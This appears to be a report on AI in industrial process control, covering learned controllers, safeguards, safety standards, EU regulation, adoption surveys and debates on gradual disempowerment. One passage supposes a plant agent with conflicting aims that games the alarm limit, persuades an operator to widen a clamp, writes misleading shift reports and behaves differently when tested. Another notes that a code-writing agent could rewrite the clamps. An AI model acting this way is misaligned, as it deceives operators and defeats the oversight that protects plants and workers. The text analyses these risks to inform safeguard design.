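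Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. At the drug company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors caused by foam in the samples were a physical problem, not a software bug. Most of the published examples come from laboratories, and none comes from a running process plant. The standard works with any device that has a programmable interface, which could include many industrial controllers. The robot makers Universal Robots and Doosan are already working with it.

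In July 2026, Hitachi and the chip maker NVIDIA were building and testing an agent platform for industrial sites, but they gave no results. Hitachi (2026) describes a supervisory agent that would delegate tasks to equipment from different manufacturers, such as control valves, four-legged robots and small camera robots. A simulation would check each task against physical limits and safety rules before the system issued it. It is unclear from the announcement whether an agent would set valve openings itself or give targets to existing controllers.

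Another Hitachi agent reads information but can't operate equipment. In a trial that Hitachi (2025) describes, maintenance staff upload photographs taken before and after a job, and the agent warns them if something looks wrong. If a warning is false, someone has to check the work again, and if the agent misses a fault, the fault remains. Many other troubleshooting agents, including ones that search error logs and suggest a repair, also can't start a machine, though they can mislead a technician.

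If a driver offers both "get temperature" and "set temperature", changing one permission may be enough to turn an agent that only reads into one that acts. An agent that is meant only to read should therefore have an account that cannot write. An instruction in the prompt is weaker protection, because the agent may not follow it.

### How a trained model reaches a controller

A trained model usually arrives as a file, much like a control program, but engineers expect to replace it more often. Machine learning operations (MLOps) is the systematic practice of training, releasing and maintaining models. Schindler, Binder and colleagues (2025) follow this process in *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models*, using a test installation that simulates a factory with three injection-moulding machines, four robot arms and a conveyor.

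1. PLCs publish their measurements, and a central system collects and stores them.
2. A cluster of graphics processors trains a model on the data.
3. A registry records each training run and version of the model.
4. Software deploys a version to a computer near the equipment, or runs it on the cluster.
5. Monitoring compares the model's performance with what people expect of it, and poor results lead to retraining.

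Schindler and colleagues first tried to place these steps on the ISA-95 levels, but this didn't help much. Training and deployment can each happen on almost any level, so the levels don't determine who is responsible. They used RAMI 4.0 instead, a reference model that describes a system by its position in the plant, its life-cycle stage and its layers, from physical equipment to business. With it, they could separate training, which needs large computers, from running the model, which may have to happen next to the machine. The mapping only assigns tasks to parts of an architecture, so a plant still has to name the people who may release a new version.

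Ordinary software companies often release updates gradually to live users and fix problems as they appear. Schindler and colleagues point out that this is difficult in a plant that runs day and night, where a bad update can damage equipment. A safer way is to run the new version beside the old one without connecting its output, and to keep the old version ready after the switch. Otherwise a biased update to a soft sensor could shift product quality as soon as a controller used the estimate, even though nobody had changed the setpoint or the control program.

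### Who can change a model after commissioning

The answer depends largely on where the model runs and how it learns:

| Who or what makes the change | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Control engineer | Downloads a new model file along with the controller's program |
| Data scientist | Releases a new version to an edge computer or server |
| Automatic retraining | Fits the model to new data on a schedule, as the cooling agent did every day |
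| The model's own update rule | Adjusts part of the model after each measurement, as on the chip-making processes |
| Outside supplier | Replaces a model that the plant uses over the internet |

Only the first of these necessarily goes through the engineering workstation, where a plant is most likely to have a formal procedure for changes. With automatic retraining, people can also change the model without meaning to. A technician who recalibrates a thermometer alters the data used to train the next version, and an operator with unusual habits may do the same.

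Agents depend on a language model that usually belongs to another company. Xia recommends designing them so that the plant can replace the language model without rebuilding the rest. This avoids dependence on one supplier, but the new model may respond differently to, for example, a jammed conveyor. The supplier can also replace the model. Chen and colleagues note that the model names they used through online services don't refer to fixed versions, so behaviour could change under the same name at every plant using the service. A PLC program that the agent had already written would be unaffected, because the controller keeps running the downloaded copy.

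## Limits, interlocks and rules around a learned controller

A model's behaviour can change without any change to the control program, so plants separate the model from the equipment with safeguards that work the same way whichever version of the model is running.

Suppose the optimiser on the distillation column, which normally keeps the steam near 10 tonnes an hour, suddenly sends a setpoint of 13. Several things can alter that command, stop it or limit its consequences. The numbers here are illustrative:

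| Safeguard | What it does | Independent of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Range clamp | Cuts 13 to 11, the highest setpoint an engineer allows | Yes, if it runs in the controller |
| Rate limit | Lets the setpoint move by at most 0.3 every ten minutes | Yes, if it runs in the controller |
| Watchdog and fallback | Hands over to conventional control when the model stops replying | Yes, but it reacts only to missing or late replies |
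| Alarm | Alerts the operator when the column's pressure reaches 2.0 bar | Yes, if it uses an instrument rather than the model's estimate |
| Operator override | Replaces the setpoint or switches the optimiser off | Only if the operator has other measurements to judge by |
| Interlock | Closes the steam valve at 2.3 bar | Mostly, though it may share a sensor and a controller with the PID loop |
| Safety instrumented system (SIS) | Closes a second steam valve at 2.6 bar | Yes, with its own sensors, logic and valve |
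| Relief valve | Opens at 3.0 bar, when the pressure overcomes a spring | Yes, it needs no signal at all |

### From the request to the relief valve

The clamp is a single line of logic:

setpoint = min( 11, max( 9, request ) )

The rate limit then compares the result with the present setpoint, so the flow controller first receives 10.3. Both limits should run in the controller that receives the command. If they run on the optimiser's server, one software fault can disable both the model and its limits. Even in the controller, the limits give little protection against an agent that can download control programs to it, because the agent could rewrite the clamp.

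The optimiser also needs a record of the setpoint the controller actually used. If it logs its own request of 13 while the clamp holds the steam at 11, and the impurity falls by 0.6 percentage points, a model retrained on this log will attribute the drop to 3 extra tonnes of steam instead of 1. It will then underestimate the effect of each tonne by two-thirds, and the optimiser will request even larger changes.

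A watchdog detects only missing updates, so a model that writes 11 every ten minutes will never trigger it, even if 11 is a poor setpoint. Engineers also have to decide what happens after a fallback. Holding the last setpoint avoids a sudden change but could leave the column at 11 all night, while returning to a standard value of 10 is safer only if 10 suits the present feed. If the model was setting the valve opening directly, a PID loop has to take over. The loop should track the actual opening while it is idle, because if the valve stands at 47 per cent and the loop restarts from an old output of 40, the steam drops abruptly.

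The interlock, the SIS and the relief valve don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. According to Le Fil IA, the butadiene column at Yokkaichi kept its interlocks and safety instrumentation when it moved to learned control, and the staff can stop the AI. But interlocks, the SIS and relief valves respond to danger rather than waste. The column's pressure may be normal while it uses 11 tonnes of steam an hour, and then only the clamp and an attentive operator limit how much steam a bad setpoint wastes.

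### How far the model can go while every limit holds

The model can raise the column's steam flow from 10 to 11 tonnes an hour in four steps over 30 minutes. If 10 was the right flow, the column now uses 24 tonnes of steam a day more than it needs, an excess of 10 per cent. At 30 dollars a tonne, that costs 720 dollars a day, or 21,600 dollars over a 30-day month. No alarm sounds, because the extra steam makes the product purer than required.

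A fixed clamp on the setpoint does not limit its error. When a light feed needs only 9.2 tonnes of steam an hour, the same upper limit lets the controller waste up to 1.8 tonnes an hour, nearly 20 per cent of what the feed needs.

Too little steam harms quality instead. In the earlier example of predictive control, a tonne of steam an hour changed the impurity by 0.4 percentage points after ten minutes, 0.8 after twenty and 1.0 after thirty. If the model moves down to the lower limit as fast as it can, the column responds like this:

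| Minutes after the first change | Steam setpoint (tonnes an hour) | Impurity (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 1.36 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 1.66 |
| 40 | 9.0 | 1.88 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 1.98 |
| 60 | 9.0 | 2.00 |

An impurity alarm set at 1.5 per cent alerts the operator after about 25 minutes. If the operator returns the steam to 10 at 30 minutes, the impurity peaks near 1.7 per cent and falls back to 1.0 per cent by the end of the hour.

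A smaller error could last much longer. At 9.6 tonnes an hour the impurity settles at 1.4 per cent, just below the alarm limit. The plant saves 9.6 tonnes of steam a day, worth 288 dollars. But if customers pay 20 dollars a tonne less for the impure product, the plant loses 2,660 dollars a day on its 133 tonnes. An optimiser with a slightly wrong price for purity might choose this setting and hold it for weeks.

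Tighter limits reduce the possible harm but also the benefit. A clamp from 9.8 to 10.2 tonnes an hour would cap the waste at 4.8 tonnes of steam a day. But the feed disturbance in the predictive control example needed an extra 0.5 tonnes an hour, so with this clamp the impurity would stay at 1.3 per cent until someone intervened. Similarly, a slower rate limit gives the operator more time to catch a bad move but also delays useful corrections.

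### Why separate limits can allow a bad combination

Suppose the optimiser also sets the column's feed, between 18 and 22 tonnes an hour, and each tonne of feed needs half a tonne of steam. A feed of 22 and a steam flow of 9 are each acceptable on their own, but together they leave the column 2 tonnes of steam an hour short, and the impurity rises to about 3 per cent. The opposite combination, 18 tonnes of feed with 11 of steam, uses 22 per cent more steam than necessary.

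The two ranges form a rectangle of permitted settings, but the good settings lie along a diagonal band inside it. A rule that keeps the ratio of steam to feed between 0.48 and 0.52 excludes the settings outside this band. The rate limits on steam and feed also have to match. If the feed jumps from 20 to 22 at once, the steam can rise only to 10.3 in its first step. The ratio is then 0.47, and the column stays outside the band for about ten minutes, until the next step.

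In a furnace, fuel flow near the top of its range and air flow near the bottom can be dangerous even though each is within its limits, because the fuel burns incompletely and produces carbon monoxide. To prevent this, conventional burner controls often raise the air before the fuel and lower the fuel before the air. If a learned model writes both setpoints, they should pass through the same logic.

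The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of settings a controller chooses. The cooling agent that Luo and colleagues tested chose 12 settings, which make 66 pairs, and its builders gave it 59 fixed rules. Engineers cannot write a rule for every combination, so they have to work out which ones matter.

### What functional safety standards require

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on a protective system working when it has to. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely acts, such as closing the steam valve at 2.6 bar, SIL 1 means it fails on fewer than 1 in 10 demands, SIL 2 on fewer than 1 in 100 and SIL 3 on fewer than 1 in 1,000.

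These standards matter even when the learned controller stays outside the SIS, because the controller affects how often the SIS has to act. Suppose the SIS fails on 1 demand in 100. If the column's pressure reaches 2.6 bar once every ten years, the SIS fails to stop it about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller that runs closer to the limits brings the pressure there every year, the SIS fails about once in 100 years, and only the relief valve is left. Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system, including one with a learned controller that did well in a simulator, causes such demands less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years.

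Putting a learned model inside the safety function is much harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above. That advice covers only fault correction and predates most of today's neural networks, so it doesn't settle whether a network may detect a dangerous pressure. The larger difficulty is that engineers normally show safety software is correct by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and a network's weights don't correspond to individual requirements.

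Testing can replace only part of that argument. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a function fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, engineers need about 300 tests without a failure, and for fewer than 1 in 1,000 they need about 3,000. The tests must also resemble real emergencies, which are rare and differ from one another.

The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The steam optimiser with its separate SIS is an example of the second. A language model that drafts the SIS logic would be a design tool, and its mistakes could end up in the system meant to protect against the optimiser's mistakes.

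TR 5469 describes methods and risks. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set out requirements in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. Application examples will follow in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. In the meantime, buyers should check what the certificate on an "AI safety" product covers, because a certificate for the hardware, or for fixed logic that supervises a network, is not evidence that the network itself meets a SIL.

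### The December 2025 advice on active control

In joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay. They want every AI-run process to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual operation, and they recommend deciding in advance how poor the AI's output may get before the failsafe is used. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because such models can make up plausible but false answers.

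The agencies recommend limits rather than a ban, and their guidance is not legally binding. It leaves room for a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which moves valves without approval but has conventional protection around it. The agencies are less concerned about models that only make recommendations, which can go through a plant's existing procedure for changes. They urge caution with models that act, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they suggest bringing in a person, with a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state as the trigger.

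They also recommend logging an AI system's actions under its own identity. If the optimiser writes 11.0 through an operator's account, an investigator can't tell who or what chose that value.

A failsafe that ends in manual operation needs somebody who can still run the column by hand. The agencies warn that staff may lose this skill if they rely on AI for long. Nobody would notice the loss until the fallback, when the plant is likely to have other problems too. Regular simulator practice or an occasional manual shift would probably help.

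#### Does a person's approval help?

If an operator must approve every change, an optimiser that proposes a new value for one setpoint every ten minutes needs 144 approvals a day. With 20 such setpoints, the control room would have to approve one change every 30 seconds around the clock. Human approval is too slow for a model that moves a valve every second.

Waiting for approval also reduces quality. In the predictive control example, a prompt increase of 0.3 tonnes of steam an hour held the forecast impurity after twenty minutes to 1.16 per cent. If the operator takes ten minutes to approve the increase, the forecast is 1.28 per cent. Part of the steam saving at Yokkaichi may have come from removing such delays.

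Approval can also become a habit. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of overreliance, and of false alarms that distract operators and add to their mental load, but they give no measurements. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested overreliance by giving some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants monitored the instruments worse than those without the aid, missing events that it didn't point out. They also followed wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. They weren't plant operators, who know their equipment and have more at stake, so the size of the effect in a control room could be quite different.

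A plant could test whether operators check the controller's proposals before approving them by occasionally showing them harmless but clearly wrong ones and counting how many they accept. If operators accept most of these, the approval step adds delay but little protection.

People can still be a useful safeguard, and they do better with few decisions and enough time for each. An engineer can approve a range once, as chip factories do with recipes, and the software can then require approval only when the model's output falls outside that range or when two sensors disagree. This is compatible with the agencies' advice, but it makes it more important to choose the range well.

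### When EU law treats a controller as a safety component

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. An industrial controller can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that EU law requires a third party to assess. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in running certain infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants and refineries are not on the infrastructure list. Under draft guidelines, the infrastructure rule applies only if a government has designated the operator as a critical entity, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

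The deciding term is therefore "safety component". The EU changed its definition in July 2026 with an amending law known as the digital omnibus, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The amendment defines a safety function as an intended purpose of preventing or reducing such risks. It also excludes systems that serve solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The wording of this exclusion appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text.

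The steam optimiser's purpose is to save energy, so only the consequences of its failure could make it a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this test to AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Such AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that schedules the heating doesn't count, because its failure leads only to discomfort or a higher bill. AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown counts because its purpose is safety.

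If a clamp and an independent SIS ensure that the steam optimiser can at worst waste steam or spoil product, the plant has a good argument that the optimiser isn't a safety component. The argument is weaker if the model can raise the pressure and the only protection is an interlock that uses the same sensor as the model. The guidelines contain no example of a learned controller on a chemical plant's valves, but Le Fil IA's conclusion that classification will depend on each site's risk analysis seems right.

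The rules are less clear about damage to equipment. The general definition covers danger to property, but the exception that brings optimisers back under the rules mentions only health and safety. An optimiser that could wreck an expensive compressor in an empty building may therefore not be covered.

Independent protection also matters in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of official examples. Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline is out of scope, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. Forecasting demand to optimise an electricity grid is out of scope because other systems handle the core safety functions.

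These legal categories don't follow the five grades of authority. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is in scope although it only reports, while an optimiser that writes setpoints may be out of scope. The line can be hard to find, since AI that detects anomalies in grid data is in scope if it supports decisions on load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. The European Commission published its draft in May 2026, before the omnibus became law, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

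#### New dates, and a separate path for machinery

The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The law firm Cooley sets the old dates beside the new ones:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in listed infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

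The main reason for the delay is that the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the timeline *AI Act* (2025), which European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes robots and presses. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that workers face two years of uncertainty, and that manufacturers' voluntary use of AI standards can't replace a legal duty. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record of why.

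The objection is partly right. Under the old timetable, the duties for machinery would have begun in August 2027, so the law delays them by one year rather than two, and the ordinary rules on machine safety still apply in the meantime. But the new requirements don't exist yet, so a manufacturer designing a machine today can't know exactly what they will be.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Such a change is fairly easy to identify in a conventional controller, but when a model retrains every night, manufacturers and regulators will have to decide how much it can change before it counts as a new design.

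## How much leverage each level gives an AI system

The clamps and shutdown systems around the distillation column limit what one bad steam setpoint can do. Software on other levels issues other kinds of command, such as job sequences, purchase orders and control programs, so comparing them takes a common measure. Leverage here means the physical or economic change that a system's outputs can cause before people or other equipment stop it. It has five parts:

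- Span is how much equipment or business the outputs affect.
- Permitted range is how far the outputs can go before a limit blocks them.
- Speed is how soon they take effect.
- Time until noticed runs from the first wrong output to the moment someone or something reacts.
- Reversibility is how quickly and cheaply people can undo the result.

This breakdown and the five grades of authority were both devised for this report. Unlike the grades, the breakdown also covers what happens after an output takes effect. It assumes that a system uses only the access its owners gave it. An intruder's reach depends on network security, which the levels don't measure.

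### Five systems in one company

Suppose the company that owns the column has four sites. Each earns 100,000 dollars a day, and together they buy 40 million dollars of feedstock a month. Each row of the table describes a mistake that a system makes while staying within its limits. All the numbers are illustrative.

| System | Span | Mistake within the permitted range | Speed | Time until noticed | Loss (dollars) | Time to undo |
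|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valve policy (Level 1) | One column | 1 tonne of steam an hour too much | Seconds | 1 day | 720 | An hour |
| Twenty-setpoint optimiser (Level 2) | Five similar columns | 10% too much steam | Minutes | 3 days | 10,800 | Several hours |
| Site scheduler (Level 3) | One site | A job order that wastes 5% of earnings | Hours | 7 days | 35,000 | Days, but the lost output is gone |
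| Enterprise planner (Level 4) | Four sites | 10% too much feedstock | Weeks | 30 days | 400,000 | Months |
| Code-writing agent (engineering access) | 40 controllers on one site | Logic that stops the site or breaks a compressor | Minutes to download, then milliseconds | Seconds to years | 100,000 for a one-day stop, 3.6 million for the compressor | An hour for the program, months for the compressor |

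Steam costs 30 dollars a tonne, and the company resells surplus feedstock at a 10 per cent discount. The compressor takes 90 days to replace, and the site earns 40 per cent less in the meantime.

The planner's loss is about 560 times the two-valve policy's, because it is about 19 times as high per day and goes unnoticed for 30 times as long. If nobody checked the column's steam bill until the end of the month, the policy would waste 21,600 dollars, and the planner's loss would be only about 19 times as large. Checking more often may therefore be the cheapest way to reduce a system's leverage. For AI agents, Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, recommends automated monitors that flag unusual actions as they happen and then halt the agent or call a person. This should work better for steam than for purchasing, because an energy balance shows roughly how much steam the column needs now, but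 nobody knows the right feedstock order until customers have bought the product.

Span tends to grow from the valve up to the monthly plan, while speed and directness fall. The planner can't raise the pressure in the column by itself, because its order has to pass through a schedule, an optimiser and a flow controller, each with its own limits. The two-valve policy can raise the pressure within minutes, and a different mistake from the one in the table could push the column as far as its interlock. The small loss in the table is therefore a poor measure of the policy's danger. The pattern also has exceptions, such as a Level 2 model that sends pressure targets to 200 pumping stations and so has a wider span than the scheduler of a single site.

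Engineering access doesn't fit this pattern. The code-writing agent affects many controllers, and its programs run at the controllers' own speed. It can also rewrite the clamps inside those controllers. The safety instrumented system still limits the damage, unless the agent can program that too. Many safety controllers have a physical key switch that blocks downloads until somebody turns it. Some programming mistakes are obvious when the program first starts, but one that matters only when the power fails during a product change may go unnoticed for years. A plant where an agent writes and downloads the control programs can therefore give AI more leverage than one with a learned policy on its main column, even if no control loop in the first plant contains a learned model.

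### A trained policy and a general agent at the same valve

Suppose a company could let either of two programs choose the column's steam setpoint, between 9 and 11 tonnes an hour. One is a policy, trained on a simulator of the column, that calculates the setpoint from temperatures, flows and levels. It contains no information about the company, the alarm system or the operators. The other is a language-model agent that can also read the manuals, the alarm list and the shift reports, and can send messages.

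The policy can fail because a sensor drifts, the reward is badly chosen or the feed is unlike anything in training. In the earlier example of a wrong price for purity, the optimiser happened to settle at 9.6 tonnes an hour, where the impurity stayed just below the alarm limit. An agent whose aim conflicted with the plant's could pick 9.6 because it had read the alarm limit. It might also persuade an operator to widen the clamp, or write a shift report that explained the impurity away. The permitted range and the time before a problem is noticed are fixed for the policy, but the agent can plan around them and perhaps change them.

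A narrow policy trained by trial and error can also learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator or a thermometer that reads low, because doing so earns more reward. But the exploit has to work through the policy's few inputs and outputs, and an engineer can look for it by feeding the policy offline the readings it would get in the plant. This check is less reliable for a general agent, which might recognise the test from other clues and behave differently in the plant.

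A general agent need not have such aims, and there seems to be no public report of one deceiving operators to gain control of plant equipment. The documented failures look like ordinary mistakes, such as the order to reverse a stuck conveyor in Xia's tests. But an agent with access to several levels could remove useful checks without intending to. In the example of the wrong sales forecast, a planner caught part of the error by looking at customers' bookings. If a single agent had written the forecast, the plan and the summary of bookings, its summary might have repeated the forecast's mistake.

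A narrow policy can also matter because the plant comes to depend on it. If the policy saves a tonne of steam an hour, switching it off costs 720 dollars a day, which the company can easily afford, but finding someone who can still balance both valves by hand may be harder. The plant can become dependent even if the policy has no aims, and the dependence grows with every year the policy works well.

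### Copies of one model in many plants

The table covers one company, but a vendor may sell the same model to hundreds. Suppose 200 plants each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a week's outage caused by a learned controller. If the faults are independent, about two plants stop in a typical year, and others can usually make up the lost output. If every plant has the same fault, the long-run average is still two outages a year, but all 200 plants would stop in the same week about once a century, leaving their customers with no other supplier.

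Shared models also make errors harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that agents built on the same model can all fail at once and confidently agree on the wrong answer, which looks the same as successful checking. If three soft sensors are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together only 0.7 per cent of the time. If the sensors are copies with the same inputs, all three are wrong together 5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote catches none of those errors.

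For most learned controllers, though, one plant's copy would be useless in another. The butadiene policy takes readings from a particular column as its inputs, and Luo and colleagues' cooling agent needed a separate configuration for each building. Plant networks are often separate from the internet and from each other, so a vendor can't necessarily update every plant at once. Each installation also needs its own engineering, which slows copying further. Liu and colleagues describe PLCs as closed product families that work poorly together. For each job, engineers choose the hardware, wire it, write and simulate the program, and then tune timers and PID loops on site.

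Some of these limits are weakening. Customers of a pretrained model such as SUPCON's TPT start from the same network, even if they adapt it afterwards. Liu and colleagues also want their agent to write programs for whatever older controller a plant already has. That would remove much of the local work that helps keep the same mistake from spreading. The programs would differ from plant to plant, but a language model prone to the shift-register error could repeat that error in many of them.

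A vendor's installed base, such as Yokogawa's 31,000 CENTUM systems or SUPCON's 100,000 control systems, shows how many customers it could reach with learned control, not how many use it. If owners upgraded 1,000 CENTUM systems in a year and trained controllers for one in twenty of them, 50 of those systems would use learned control.

### What adoption surveys measure

Surveys come closer to counting actual use. The largest is a US government survey, whose results on AI appear in Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The others come from companies that advise manufacturers or sell them technology:

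- the consultancy Deloitte, in Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026);
- the network-equipment maker Cisco, in Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026);
- the automation company Rockwell, in Rockwell Automation's *State of Smart Manufacturing Report*;
- the data-software company HiveMQ, in HiveMQ's *The 2026 Industrial AI Readiness Report* (2026);
- Parsec, which sells manufacturing execution systems.

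| Survey | Who answered | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | About 117,000 US businesses of all kinds, a response rate of about 10% | AI use in any business function | 18% |
| Deloitte | More than 140 manufacturers | Areas where they use AI | Quality 62%, production 57%, logistics and supply chain 49% |
| Cisco | Over 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries, at companies with revenue above 100 million dollars | "Exploring or deploying" AI for process automation | 56% of early adopters, 67% of mature ones |
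| Rockwell Automation | 1,560 decision-makers in 17 countries | Share of operations that are "AI augmented" | 34% |
| HiveMQ | 272 industrial professionals | AI embedded in most core processes | 7% |
| Parsec | 400 IT leaders, from a survey of 1,200 manufacturers | AI and automation at scale across all sites | 10% |

The results differ so much largely because the surveys ask different questions. Of all 1,200 manufacturers Parsec surveyed, 72 per cent had adopted AI in some form. Wording alone can have a large effect. The survey reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which Bonney and colleagues also analyse, asked until November 2025 whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about any business function. The share answering yes rose from about 10 to about 20 per cent, according to the Federal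 Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026). Most of that increase probably comes from uses that the old question left out, such as marketing.

Two of the surveys seem to disagree about where companies use AI, but they sampled different kinds of companies. Bonney and colleagues found that production, sourcing and distribution were the least common of the 15 business functions they measured, while sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 per cent of the firms that use AI. In Deloitte's survey, quality and production were the most common. The government sample that Bonney and colleagues used includes shops and law firms, many of which have no production line, and only about 12 per cent of its manufacturers reported using AI. Deloitte surveyed a much smaller group of manufacturers, and companies already interested in AI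 may have been more willing to answer.

Production covers roughly Levels 0 to 3, and sourcing belongs to Level 4. The low figure for sourcing fits the lack of public cases of agents placing orders on their own. But no survey here separates Level 1 from Level 2, or AI that only advises from AI that controls the process. An "AI augmented" operation could therefore have a learned controller on its valves or a chatbot that answers questions about the manual.

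Of these surveys, Deloitte's comes closest to covering the upper grades of authority, with 18 per cent of respondents reporting use of "Physical AI / closed-loop systems", or about 25 companies if the sample was 140. But the category combines robots with process control, and the use of robots to move boxes reveals little about who sets the steam flow to a column. Deloitte also found that only about one use case in five had spread consistently across a company's sites. In HiveMQ's survey, 55 per cent were using AI for process optimisation or planning to do so. But HiveMQ's *Accelerating Industrial AI in 2026* reports that 36 per cent of respondents were still running pilots and 32 per cent were doing research without concrete plans.

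A more useful survey would record how many control loops at a site have a learned model that changes a setpoint or an output without approval, and how often operators switch the model off. Until somebody collects this data, we won't know how many plants use learned control, and people debating AI's growing power in industry will have to rely on individual cases.

### The argument that integration gives AI systems power

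Some AI risk researchers think companies could gradually hand control of the economy to AI, even if no AI system tries to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. If machines do that work better and more cheaply, that need disappears and people lose much of their influence. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that lets AI decide. AI labour can also be too fast and complex to supervise, and it costs little to copy, whereas people take years to train. Companies that expect to automate a job therefore stop training people for it, which makes them more dependent on automation.

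AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives a more concrete version. In one story, software takes over managers' decisions, and companies that don't adopt it lose business. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other and form a "production web". They supply cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that they do any harm. By the time people realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs to shut down. In a second story, software takes over engineering jobs before management jobs, and the ending is the same. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop that keeps pushing production towards greater speed, whichever company or program takes the next step.

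The automation levels support part of this. Critch's two stories begin with management software and coding software. These correspond to the enterprise planner and the code-writing agent, which have the largest losses in the leverage table. Neither needs a learned model on a valve, so measuring AI's influence by the number of learned controllers at Level 1 would miss both routes.

In Grant Thornton's *Manufacturing insights 2026 AI impact survey* (2026), 45 per cent of manufacturers named competitive pressure as the main reason they use AI. Even small savings can matter. If a plant's costs are 95 per cent of its sales, cutting them by 1 per cent raises profit by 19 per cent.

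But this pressure threatens some safeguards more than others. Approving each setpoint takes time and lowers product quality, so plants have good reason to stop doing it. A clamp costs almost nothing, and a separate safety system prevents accidents that could close the plant, so removing either saves little. People who can run the column by hand are expensive and rarely needed, so they are probably the safeguard that competition will remove first. If Hubei Xingrui's reduced staff of 80 worked in four shift teams, each team would have 20 people instead of 65, and the plant would have trouble going back to manual operation. Only 7 per cent of the manufacturers in Grant Thornton's survey had a tested plan for an AI incident.

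The claim that AI is too fast to supervise is weaker on the lower levels. PID loops have always acted faster than anyone could approve each action, so engineers control them by setting limits in advance. This works because a safe range for steam is fairly easy to write down. A spending cap can also limit a purchasing agent, but it won't show whether the agent is making bad deals. For a code-writing agent, no simple range separates good programs from bad ones. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about oversight therefore applies more to planning and engineering than to the fastest decisions in the plant.

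So far, there is little sign of the process in jobs overall. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66 per cent of US firms that use AI use it only to assist with tasks, and AI-related job cuts occurred in 2 per cent of firms. Cuts were more common in firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations around it. This fits the argument's prediction, but a correlation in one survey doesn't show that AI caused the cuts. Much of the argument is also about voting, taxes and culture, which evidence from factories can't settle.

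### The argument that slow and varied integration keeps that power small

In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. In the past, people have noticed what a technology was doing to them, argued about it and organised against it. Countries have also adopted technologies at different speeds and for different purposes. A forecast that extends present trends and leaves out conflict will therefore miss many ways events could branch or reverse.

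This resistance appears on a small scale in plants. Operators at Yokkaichi phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, and security agencies have advised limiting active control. In Deloitte's survey, 35 per cent of respondents named resistance to change among the main obstacles. Cisco found that 43 per cent of companies had little or no collaboration between their IT and OT teams, which must slow any system that connects the two.

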